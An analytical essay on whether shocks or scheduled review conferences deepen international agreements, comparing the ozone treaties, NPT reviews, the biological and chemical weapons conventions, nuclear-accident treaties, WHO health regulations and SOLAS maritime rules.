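A similar problem has arisen with HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making certain other chemicals. *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, by EIA, a campaign group that attends the meetings, reports that measured emissions are far above what countries declare. In 2025 the smaller negotiating groups spent more time on this subject than on any other. The parties asked their panels for further analysis, and in November 2026 they encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on atmospheric measurements.

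The same meeting, held in Kigali from 2 to 7 November, adopted 22 decisions. The most expensive gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new and the rest is left over from earlier years. The parties could not agree on proposals to improve licensing and data reporting and to combat illegal trade. They had already postponed that subject in 2025 and will return to the proposals in 2027.

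The treaty still appears to be achieving its main purpose. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The next assessment is on the four-year schedule. The executive summary of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

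The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, after a small one in 2025. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to a powerful ring of winds around the South Pole and calculates that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. Koremenos would call such weather effects noise. Without a standing body of scientists to separate them from the effect of the treaty, governments might have concluded from the small hole in 2025 that they could relax, and from the large one in 2026 that the limits had failed.

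The parties now face a test of whether they will act on new knowledge that causes no public alarm. The treaty exempts feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators made this exception because they assumed only about 0.5 percent of the material would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising feedstock emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

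The parties discussed feedstocks in 2025 but reached no agreement. In July 2026, according to the trade publication Refindustry, they also failed to reach consensus on a proposal to bring nitrous oxide under the Protocol. Nitrous oxide destroys ozone and comes largely from farming. Controlling it would affect far more people than the handful of companies that once made CFCs, and farmers have no simple substitute for nitrogen fertiliser. It would also require an amendment, as controlling HFCs did, because the gas is not on the treaty's lists.

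## Weapons treaties whose reviews stalled

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have held eleven review conferences since 1975 and have never changed the treaty's text. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have held nine and still have no inspectors. Both treaties have regular review dates, like the ozone treaties, but their parties decide by consensus and cannot use an adjustment to tighten a duty for everyone. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention hold the same kind of review but can also vote, as they did in 2018.

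### The nuclear reviews after 1995

When the parties made the NPT permanent in 1995, they also agreed that later reviews should set aims for the next five years as well as judge the last five. At the first conference under this arrangement, in 2000, they adopted a final document of more than 150 paragraphs by consensus. Rauf (2000), in *An Unequivocal Success?*, highlighted the document's "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear weapons and its thirteen practical steps towards disarmament.

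Most if not all of the treaty's five nuclear powers later went back on the thirteen steps, according to the Acronym Institute (2019), a British disarmament group. At the next review, in 2005, the American delegation refused to treat the steps as a starting point, and the conference agreed only on a technical report of its own activities.

| Year | Agreed document? | Main agreement or dispute |
|---|---|---|
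| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Whether the steps agreed in 2000 still counted, among other disputes |
| 2010 | Yes | A plan of 64 actions, with disagreements recorded in a separate section |
| 2015 | No | A proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which the United States opposed |
| 2022 | No | Wording on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia opposed |
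| 2026 | No | A paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme |

Neither of the two agreed documents added a legal duty. Hartwell and Spilman (2026) note in *The False Binary* that most governments, especially the nuclear powers, do not regard such texts as legally binding. They also find no clear link between agreement at a conference and progress afterwards.

The 2026 conference came closer to agreement than many had expected. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft early to leave time for bargaining. That draft was 13 pages long, and the last version was eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut, including passages on no first use of nuclear weapons, on a successor to the expired New START treaty between the United States and Russia, and on human control over nuclear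 weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament, though they disagreed about much else.

By the last day, 22 May, the main dispute was over a statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet decided not to put the text to the conference.

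One useful change was lost with the rest of the package. Early drafts would have had the nuclear powers present reports on their own conduct and take questions in every review cycle. The last draft limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary", which *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) takes to mean a meeting without outside organisations. The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China did not want to split the package.

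### How one state can stop a document

The NPT requires neither a final document nor consensus, but the parties' rules of procedure call for every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance. Rauf (2021) writes in *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference* that, in practice, consensus means nobody voices an objection. A government can let a text pass even if it dislikes much of it, but a single objection blocks the text.

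The same rules allow a two-thirds majority vote after a 48-hour delay, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way. The veto is therefore a custom, and governments keep to it partly because each may need it one day.

The veto also affects the drafting before anyone uses it, because a president who expects an objection removes the passage in advance. In 2026 Viet dropped paragraphs on North Korea and on safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently because of Russian objections, which upset Japan, South Korea and several European governments. Because the document must be agreed as a whole, a dispute about one country can also block paragraphs on unrelated subjects. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue.

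That pattern may make the problem look narrower than it is. Hartwell and Spilman mention the view that the 2015 draft was too unpopular to pass even if the Middle East dispute had been settled, though they present it only as a possibility. Elbahtimy, who watched the last day in 2026, saw widespread indifference to the weakened text, even among the treaty's usual supporters. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure both to the Iran war and to the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. The veto made it easy for one country to stop the text, but a better text would have had more defenders.

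A president can put some pressure on a blocking state by tabling the draft, which forces the state to object publicly. Viet chose not to, to stay neutral, and could say afterwards that no single state had blocked consensus. Even public blame may not matter much. Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a document a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). Einhorn, who had served in the American delegation at five of these conferences, explains in *The NPT Review Process* (2016) that threats of failure have little effect because reviews had failed about half the time without visible harm, and because some governments would rather have no document than one that contains proposals they oppose.

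Voting would have produced more documents, but they probably would not have restrained the states that matter most. In 2017 a majority of the world's governments, frustrated with the NPT, negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons and adopted it by 122 votes to one. No state that has nuclear weapons has joined. A review conference could not have forced those states to disarm either, because amending the NPT requires approval from a majority of its parties, including all of its five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's Board.

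### Nuclear shocks after 1995

The NPT has had many shocks since 1995. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. Within about a year, investigators had exposed a network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded with resolution 1540, which requires every country to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. The resolution took effect without ratification because the Council can impose duties on all UN members.

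The NPT parties met a year later and could not even agree on what a state owes the others when it withdraws from the treaty. The shock had led to stricter rules, but these came from the UN Security Council, which has only fifteen members, and none of the five permanent members used its veto. The new duties also fell mainly on smugglers and careless exporters, whom no government wanted to defend.

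More recent shocks have involved the parties' own conduct and have made agreement harder. Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites exposed dangers that the treaty does little to prevent. The governments involved attended the conferences that followed and could object to any account of what they had done. In 2022, delegates were very close to agreeing on a text when Russia demanded last-minute changes to the passage on the plant.

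### Biological weapons: from data exchange to a failed protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

Scheduled reviews did deepen the agreement modestly. At the second review conference, in 1986, the parties agreed to exchange information every year on laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and on unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added vaccine factories, national laws and past weapons programmes. States had reported none of this before, but nobody checks the reports and there is no penalty for failing to send one. In most years, fewer than half of the parties have taken part. The Soviet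 Union took part while running the world's largest biological weapons programme.

The 1991 conference also appointed experts to study whether verification was technically possible. They reported in 1993, and a special conference in 1994 set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Talks began in 1995. By spring 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept some randomly chosen visits, and allow investigations when other states suspected a violation. It would also have created a permanent organisation to run the system.

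In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes would not fix it. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but could expose commercial secrets and defensive research. The drug industry had similar worries. Other governments also objected, notably to how the draft handled export controls, and may have found it convenient that the United States objected first. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiation stopped.

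The review process had turned a technical question into a nearly finished treaty within ten years, without any vote and with little public attention. It failed when a powerful government had to accept a real burden.

### Why the Soviet programme led to no inspections

The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its own programme. From the early 1970s it developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised its suspicions publicly in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the conference ended with a declaration of support for the treaty.

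Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev because they did not want to endanger his reforms. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and that its military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

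This was a much larger violation than Iraq's, because the programme had produced usable weapons and had run for nearly the whole life of the treaty. Yet the only inspections that followed came from a September 1992 agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States, which provided for visits to civilian sites first and military ones later. American and British teams visited several Biopreparat facilities, and Russian teams visited sites in both countries, including private drug plants. The three governments never agreed on terms for visiting the military laboratories, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. Russia has still not opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

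Part of the explanation is that Russia was too powerful for anyone to impose inspections on it. Unlike Iraq after its defeat in 1991, Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads and a veto in the Security Council, and Western governments needed its cooperation to remove Soviet nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

Power does not explain why the other parties failed to create a system among themselves. Nuclear safeguards grew stronger even though North Korea also defied inspectors in 1993. A second reason is that biological weapons are much harder to detect than nuclear ones. A nuclear bomb programme needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, and large plants that leave traces. A biological weapon can start from a small sample grown in the same equipment that makes vaccines, and its makers can destroy the evidence in hours.

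Iraq provided the best test of whether inspections can uncover a biological weapons programme. From 1991 UN inspectors could enter any site in the country, and that year they visited Al Hakam, its main biological weapons factory. Iraq told them that the plant made animal feed. It admitted to producing biological agents only in July 1995, after inspectors found that it had imported many tonnes more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. The case supports both sides of the argument about verification, because persistent inspectors with import records did succeed, but only after four years of unlimited access.

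The invented calculation used earlier shows how much this matters. There, nuclear inspections raised the chance of catching a hidden programme by 0.5, and a state accepted their cost of 40 units once it put the chance of such a programme above 8 percent. If biological inspections raise the chance of detection by only 0.05, the state accepts if

(chance of a hidden programme) × 1,000 × 0.05 > 40,

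that is, only above 80 percent. News of the Soviet programme could make governments far more suspicious without bringing many of them to that level.

The third reason is that nobody could act quickly. In 1991 the IAEA already had a Director General, trained inspectors, a Board that met several times a year, and legal powers it was not fully using. The biological convention had none of these. Its parties first gave it a permanent staff in 2006, when they created a support unit of three people. It had no one to test inspection methods, estimate their cost or keep ministers' attention on a proposal, all of which the IAEA's secretariat did between 1991 and 1997.

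The last two reasons probably explain more than Russia's power does. In 1993, a year after Yeltsin's admission, Russia and the United States both signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which subjected their large stockpiles to international inspection. They could accept intrusive checks on chemical weapons because governments had long worked on verifying them and believed that verification could be effective. Yeltsin's admission may have helped start the protocol talks, but the parties had already asked for the expert study in September 1991, before he made it.

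### The anthrax letters and the working group

In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and sickened 17 others in the United States. The convention's fifth review conference, scheduled before the attacks, opened in Geneva a few weeks later, when the public was frightened and the protocol draft was only months old. If the account of policy windows given earlier is right, a deeper treaty should have had its best chance in decades.

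Instead, on the last day of the conference, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol. Other delegations were furious, and Tóth, who was also chairing this conference, suspended it for a year to prevent a complete collapse. When the parties returned in November 2002, they settled for annual meetings on limited subjects such as national laws and the security of pathogens.

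The attack had strengthened the case for action but not for inspecting states. The American government treated it as terrorism and responded with tighter laboratory rules, research money and stockpiles of vaccines and drugs. A 2002 law required laboratories holding dangerous pathogens to register and people with access to the pathogens to pass background checks. The FBI concluded years later that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent the letters. Routine international visits would probably not have caught one employee misusing a legal sample, so supporters of the protocol could not show that it would have prevented the attack.

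Verification returned to the agenda through a scheduled review, the ninth conference in 2022, where the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group has seven topics, including scientific developments and international assistance (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Its mandate covers "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026).

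Progress has been slow. In February 2026 the Russian delegation described the discussion as merely a "first reading" of the text, a description the Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, firmly rejected (CBW Events, *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice*, 2026). The session ended with a procedural report and a revised draft decision (CBW Events, *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026). In August delegates had trouble formally approving passages they had already agreed on informally (CBW Events, *WG9*, 2026).

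The group met again in December. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that artificial intelligence could dramatically increase the danger from biological weapons, and that he called for stronger controls. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027. So far the group has not produced a protocol or an inspectorate.

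### Chemical weapons: two meetings in 2018

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). For years its inspectors could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria but had no mandate to say who. In 2015 the Security Council gave that mandate to a joint team of the OPCW and the United Nations, which found that the Syrian government had carried out the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the mandate, and the team closed that November.

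On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. On 7 April a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about forty people. Britain and its allies then asked for a special session of the Chemical Weapons Convention's members, which requires the support of one-third of them.

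The session met in The Hague. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the proposal went beyond the convention. Under the convention's rules, members should seek consensus, but if they cannot reach it within a further 24 hours, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. On 27 June they approved the proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 71 needed. This gave the OPCW authority to identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria, and to help any other member that asked it to investigate an attack on its own territory.

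The scheduled review conference opened on 21 November, less than five months later. It lasted nine days and ended without an agreed report, mainly because of disputes over Syria and the June decision. The chairman issued a summary on his own responsibility. The next review, in 2023, also ended without an agreed report.

Both meetings legally had the same voting rule, so the rule does not explain the difference between them. A review conference is a special session of the same body, and the members could have voted on its report. They kept to consensus because a review report is supposed to express the common view of all the parties, which a report adopted over Russian objections would not have done. The June session had a single operational decision to make, and supporters of that decision had called the session to make it and gathered their votes in advance.

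The shock alone was not enough either. The attacks in Syria had also alarmed the Security Council, but Russia could stop the investigators there with a veto. At the OPCW, Russia opposed much the same investigative power and lost the vote. The two cases are close to a controlled comparison of decision rules, although the Salisbury and Douma attacks came after the Security Council veto and had added to the alarm by the time the OPCW voted.

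But the OPCW's members had been able to vote since 1997 and had never before given the inspectors this power. The attacks seem to have made governments willing to use a rule they normally avoided, and the rule let them act before their alarm faded. The decision also needed no ratification, and most of the states voting for it had little reason to fear being investigated themselves. The Syrian government refused to admit the new investigators, but they still blamed its air force for several attacks, including the one on Douma.

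At their regular annual meeting in November 2019, the members also added Novichok agents to the convention's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, the first time they had extended it. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, but the listing required members to declare any production, keep it to very small amounts for permitted purposes such as protective research, and accept inspections. It took effect for all members in June 2020 without ratification, much like an ozone adjustment.

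This time the members adopted two proposals without a vote, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, and another from Russia that covered further chemicals. Russia probably found this easier to accept because listing the chemicals did not involve accusing anyone, and Russia had chosen some of them itself. The shock of the Salisbury attack had put Novichoks on the agenda, but the members finished the work at a regular meeting twenty months later.

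### What stalled reviews keep alive

Supporters of the review process argue that a conference can be useful even without a final document, because delegates still submit proposals, question one another and learn which objections are serious. Rauf, who attended NPT meetings from 1987 to 2019, thinks failures to agree reflect deeper political disputes rather than a broken process. He quotes Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided in 1995, as saying that a conference president is no magician: "The rabbit must be in the hat and must want to come out."

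Some evidence suggests that ideas survive these failures. At the 1990 NPT conference, which ended without a final document, a widely supported proposal invited the IAEA to consider new safeguards approaches, including random inspections. Einhorn sees this proposal as an early form of the Additional Protocol. The 1985 conference had called for exporters to supply nuclear goods only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and the main exporting states made this a condition of supply in 1992.

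Both ideas became rules only after the discovery of Iraq's programme, so the reviews do not fully explain the change. The reviews did help to ensure that governments already knew the proposals when they became willing to act. In the chemical case, however, reviews contributed little to the idea of naming culprits, which came from the Security Council's joint team.

Einhorn would make this function the main purpose of NPT reviews. The parties would publish a report listing each proposal and the countries that support it, instead of trying to agree on everything. A single objector could no longer keep an idea out of the record, and the conference would have more time to discuss substance. Hartwell and Spilman also recommend looking beyond the single consensus document, for instance by adopting separate decisions on subjects where the parties agree, an option Russia and China refused in 2026.

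Elbahtimy considers the defence too comforting, arguing that three failed reviews in a row show that the parties no longer agree on what the NPT is for, and that a treaty loses authority when its members stop putting effort into it. The 2026 draft had so little substance left that adopting it might not have proved much either, but governments that cannot jointly describe a treaty's problems seem unlikely to agree on stricter duties.

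The usefulness of a surviving proposal also depends on who can adopt it. Proposals from NPT reviews can go to the IAEA's Board or to the group of exporting states, neither of which has to wait for the next conference. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable body. Its parties kept meeting nearly every year after its protocol failed in 2001, but they did not agree to discuss verification again until 2022.

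## What the cases show when the failures are counted

The Soviet biological weapons programme violated a major treaty for nearly as long as the treaty had existed, and its exposure led to no lasting inspections. People who argue that shocks produce agreements seldom mention this case but nearly always cite Chernobyl. Wilkinson and colleagues, for example, write that international regimes "have rarely emerged from foresight alone" and illustrate this with Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis.

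People who argue this way start from a successful agreement and look back for its cause. They will usually find something alarming in the preceding years, but they miss the shocks that led to no agreement. Suppose 100 shocks occur and ten lead to a treaty. If people remember all ten successes but only five of the 90 failures, they will think shocks produce treaties two times out of three, when the true rate is one in ten.

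Scheduled reviews have nearly the opposite problem. A failed review conference is easy to count because it has a date, a president and abandoned drafts, while a review that speeds up the phase-out of an industrial chemical gets little attention outside the industry. A comparison based on famous cases will therefore overrate shocks and underrate reviews.

A fairer test chooses the shocks first, using a measure that takes no account of what governments did afterwards.

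### The seven worst nuclear accidents

Nuclear accidents suit this test because they have an official severity scale with seven levels. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, each level is about ten times as severe as the one below it. Level 5 is an "accident with wider consequences". The scale dates from 1990, so experts rated earlier accidents retrospectively.

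The IAEA's leaflet, printed in 2008, gives five examples at Level 5 or above. A chart in the *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* (2013), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, adds Fukushima and a 1952 accident at Chalk River, a Canadian research reactor, for a total of seven. The less familiar ones are Kyshtym, where a tank of waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant; Windscale, where a British reactor caught fire; and Goiânia in Brazil, where scavengers broke open a radiation source from an abandoned clinic and four people died.

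The table shows whether governments adopted a new treaty or protocol on nuclear safety, emergencies or liability within five years of each accident.

| Accident | Level | New treaty or protocol within five years | Was it a response to the accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalk River, December 1952 | 5 | None | |
| Kyshtym, September 1957 | 6 | Paris Convention on liability, July 1960 | No |
| Windscale, October 1957 | 5 | Paris Convention on liability, July 1960 | Probably not |
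| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | 5 | Protocol to the Paris Convention, November 1982 | Probably not |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | 7 | Notification and assistance conventions, September 1986 | Yes |
| Goiânia, September 1987 | 5 | Joint Protocol on liability, September 1988 | No |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | 7 | None | |

Judged by dates alone, five of the seven accidents led to a treaty. Judged by what the treaties were for, only Chernobyl did.

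The Soviet government kept the Kyshtym accident secret for decades, so the Paris Convention cannot have been a response to it. Windscale was public and may have made European governments a little more eager to settle who would pay for an accident. But the drafters had other reasons, which the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* describes as compensating the public adequately and limiting liability so that claims would not hold back a growing industry. The United States had passed its own liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, a few weeks before either accident.

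WNTI's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) places the Joint Protocol two years after Chernobyl on its timeline. The protocol also came within a year of Goiânia, but it linked two treaty systems for power plants and similar installations, and neither covered medical sources like the one in Goiânia.

Many such matches would occur by chance. Governments adopted treaties or protocols in this field in 1960, 1962, 1963, 1964, 1971, 1982, 1986, 1988, 1994, 1997 and 2004. A date picked at random between the start of 1952 and the end of 2011 has a little over a 60 percent chance of being followed by one of them within five years. Seven random dates would therefore produce about four matches, compared with five for the seven accidents.

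The result also depends on the definitions. Someone who counted the IAEA's founding statute, adopted in October 1956, could credit Chalk River with a treaty as well, although the statute grew out of an American proposal to share civil nuclear technology. The five-year limit can also exclude real effects. Chernobyl helped bring about the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* calls the cornerstone of the international system, but governments adopted it only in 1994, eight years after the accident.

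Even the stricter count of one in seven is weak evidence. If every severe accident had the same independent chance of leading to a treaty, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would run from below 1 percent to about 58 percent. The IAEA warns against using its scale to compare countries, partly because so few events occur at Level 2 and above. The scale also measures physical severity rather than alarm. Kyshtym, at Level 6, frightened almost nobody abroad, while Three Mile Island, at Level 5, changed nuclear policy in several countries.

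A severe accident is not enough by itself to produce a new treaty. Three Mile Island, Goiânia and Fukushima were severe and well publicised, but none of them led to one.

### Ten years to revise the health regulations

In disease control, a routine request and a shock both played a part, and the dates show roughly what each contributed. The International Health Regulations are the binding rules under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO members first adopted them in 1951, under another name, to control six diseases. *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective* traces how later amendments shortened the list until, in 1981, only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained. Ordinary amendments can evidently narrow an agreement too, although one reason here was the eradication of smallpox.

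By the mid-1990s the rules were of little use. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) points out that the rules restricted WHO to information from governments, which often had reason to withhold it. David Heymann said at the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* that some countries did not report outbreaks because they feared economic sanctions.

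In May 1995 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, asked the organisation's staff to prepare a revision of the International Health Regulations. The request was partly a response to recent outbreaks. Cholera had returned to South America in 1991, and plague in India had caused panic and disrupted trade in 1994. But no single event explains the timing, and governments were under no particular pressure to finish the revision.

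Nearly eight years after the request to revise the International Health Regulations, there was still no agreed text. Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, describes an intensive technical consultation followed by talks in which governments took over the draft and changed every part of it. WHO tested having countries report groups of symptoms instead of named diseases, but this worked poorly. According to Heymann, the revision process also produced a global network for responding to outbreaks, which proved useful in 2003.

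SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002, and the Chinese government concealed its extent for months. The old International Health Regulations did not require China to report it, because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003. On 28 May, with the outbreak still going on, the World Health Assembly adopted a new resolution on revising the regulations and aimed to finish in 2005. The members adopted the revised regulations on 23 May 2005.

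The new text requires countries to report any event that could become an international health emergency, whatever the disease. They must keep a national contact point for WHO and build their ability to detect and respond to outbreaks. WHO may act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. The regulations took effect in 2007 without the usual wait for ratification, because WHO's constitution makes such regulations binding on every member that does not reject them within a set period.

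Accounts of the revision differ on how much SARS mattered. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes the Assembly as "pushed into action" by it. The article *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* says only that the experience "contributed to the urgency to finish the revision". The weaker description fits the dates better, because the members had asked for new rules almost eight years before the alert and much of the technical work was done. Still, they finished the revision only two years and two months after the alert, having failed to finish it before, which is hard to explain if SARS had little effect. Outbreaks of avian influenza in 2004 probably helped keep up the pressure.

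### COVID-19 and the unfinished annex

The next global emergency changed much less. When an influenza pandemic began in 2009, the regulations already required a periodic review of how they were working, and WHO's Executive Board widened the first review to cover the response to the pandemic. Hardiman reports that the review committee worked for more than a year and made 15 recommendations, which the Assembly endorsed and WHO's departments put into their work plans. But the members added no duties to the regulations, so, as after Fukushima, a shock and a scheduled review had coincided without deepening the agreement.

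The pandemic was milder than many had feared, which may explain the weak response. But the Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people and exposed serious delays at WHO, also led to no new binding duties.

COVID-19 led to new rules, though slowly. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. Nearly two years later, in December 2021, its members agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they also began work on amending the health regulations. They adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, creating a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency" and a committee to help countries carry out their duties. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most members, but the United States rejected them.

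The World Health Assembly adopted the separate Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. The United States, which was leaving the organisation, took no part. A committee had approved the agreement the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions.

That agreement is still not in force, because governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return participating manufacturers would reserve some of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests for WHO to distribute. Under the main text, these manufacturers should aim to make 20 percent of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

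Members missed their first deadline for the annex, the Assembly of May 2026. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that they extended the talks by a year on 22 May. When negotiators met in July, they had two models to consider, a federated one from African countries and a hybrid one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, existing databases and legally binding contracts. They differ on who would hold the samples and data, on what terms others could obtain them, and when a company would start to owe something in return.

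Governments also disagree about the contracts. Some want the annex to include complete standard contracts, while others want only minimum requirements, after which WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer. The Assembly could have held a special session in late 2026 if negotiators had agreed early, but Buder found that few people in the talks expected this. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* now gives May 2027 as the target. Countries can start ratifying the agreement only after that, and 60 must do so for it to take effect.

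SARS killed fewer than 800 people, and new rules followed in a little over two years. COVID-19 caused more than seven million reported deaths, and its main agreement may take effect a decade after the virus appeared, if at all. How quickly new rules follow a shock evidently does not depend only on its severity. Governments could return to a half-finished revision in 2003, but in 2020 they had to start again, and the pandemic had divided them. Poorer countries had seen richer ones buy up the vaccines, while the United States and China were arguing over where the virus came from.

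The method also made a difference, because amending the existing regulations took about a year less than writing a new agreement, and the amendments took effect without ratification. A disaster seems to be a poor time to start a complicated exchange between groups of countries that distrust each other, even if the disaster makes the exchange seem necessary.

### Ship safety after the *Titanic*

The rules on safety at sea began with the sinking of the *Titanic*, but the reform that later made them easy to tighten had a more routine origin. The ship sank on 15 April 1912 after hitting an iceberg, and about 1,500 people died. It had lifeboats for only about half of those on board, which was still more than British law required. The law set the number of boats by a ship's size, but its highest category was "10,000 tons and upwards", and the *Titanic* measured about 46,000 tons.

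No standing international body dealt with ship safety, so Britain invited the main maritime powers to a conference in London. On 20 January 1914 they signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). It required places in lifeboats for everyone on board, continuous radio watch on larger ships, and a patrol to look for ice in the North Atlantic. The First World War prevented the treaty from taking effect as planned, although several countries applied parts of it. Shipping companies had rushed to add lifeboats soon after the Titanic sank, so the lifeboat rule partly required what they were already doing. Downs and colleagues saw that this kind of overlap makes it hard to judge how deep a treaty is.

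Governments replaced SOLAS with new versions in 1929, 1948 and 1960. By then the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, was responsible for keeping it up to date. This proved almost impossible because an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, IMO adopted amendments to the 1960 treaty in six different years between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances. Most governments probably had no strong objection, but few hurried to accept amendments because doing so meant paperwork and sometimes new legislation.

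The 1974 version of SOLAS solved this with tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as consent. An amendment to most of the technical rules takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the parties object beforehand, or the objectors together own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Governments normally have two years to object, but IMO's safety committee can shorten this to one.

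Suppose a treaty has 150 parties. Forty approve an amendment, ten with small fleets object, and 100 never reply. The amendment fails under the 1960 rule because it needs 100 acceptances and has only 40. It takes effect under the 1974 rule because it would take 51 objections to stop it. The governments' responses are the same in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because the rules treat the 100 that never replied differently.

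IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Unlike an ozone adjustment, such an amendment does not bind a government that has objected to it, so the procedure is better at overcoming delay than opposition. It is still much closer to an adjustment than to an ordinary amendment, because a government must act to stay out.

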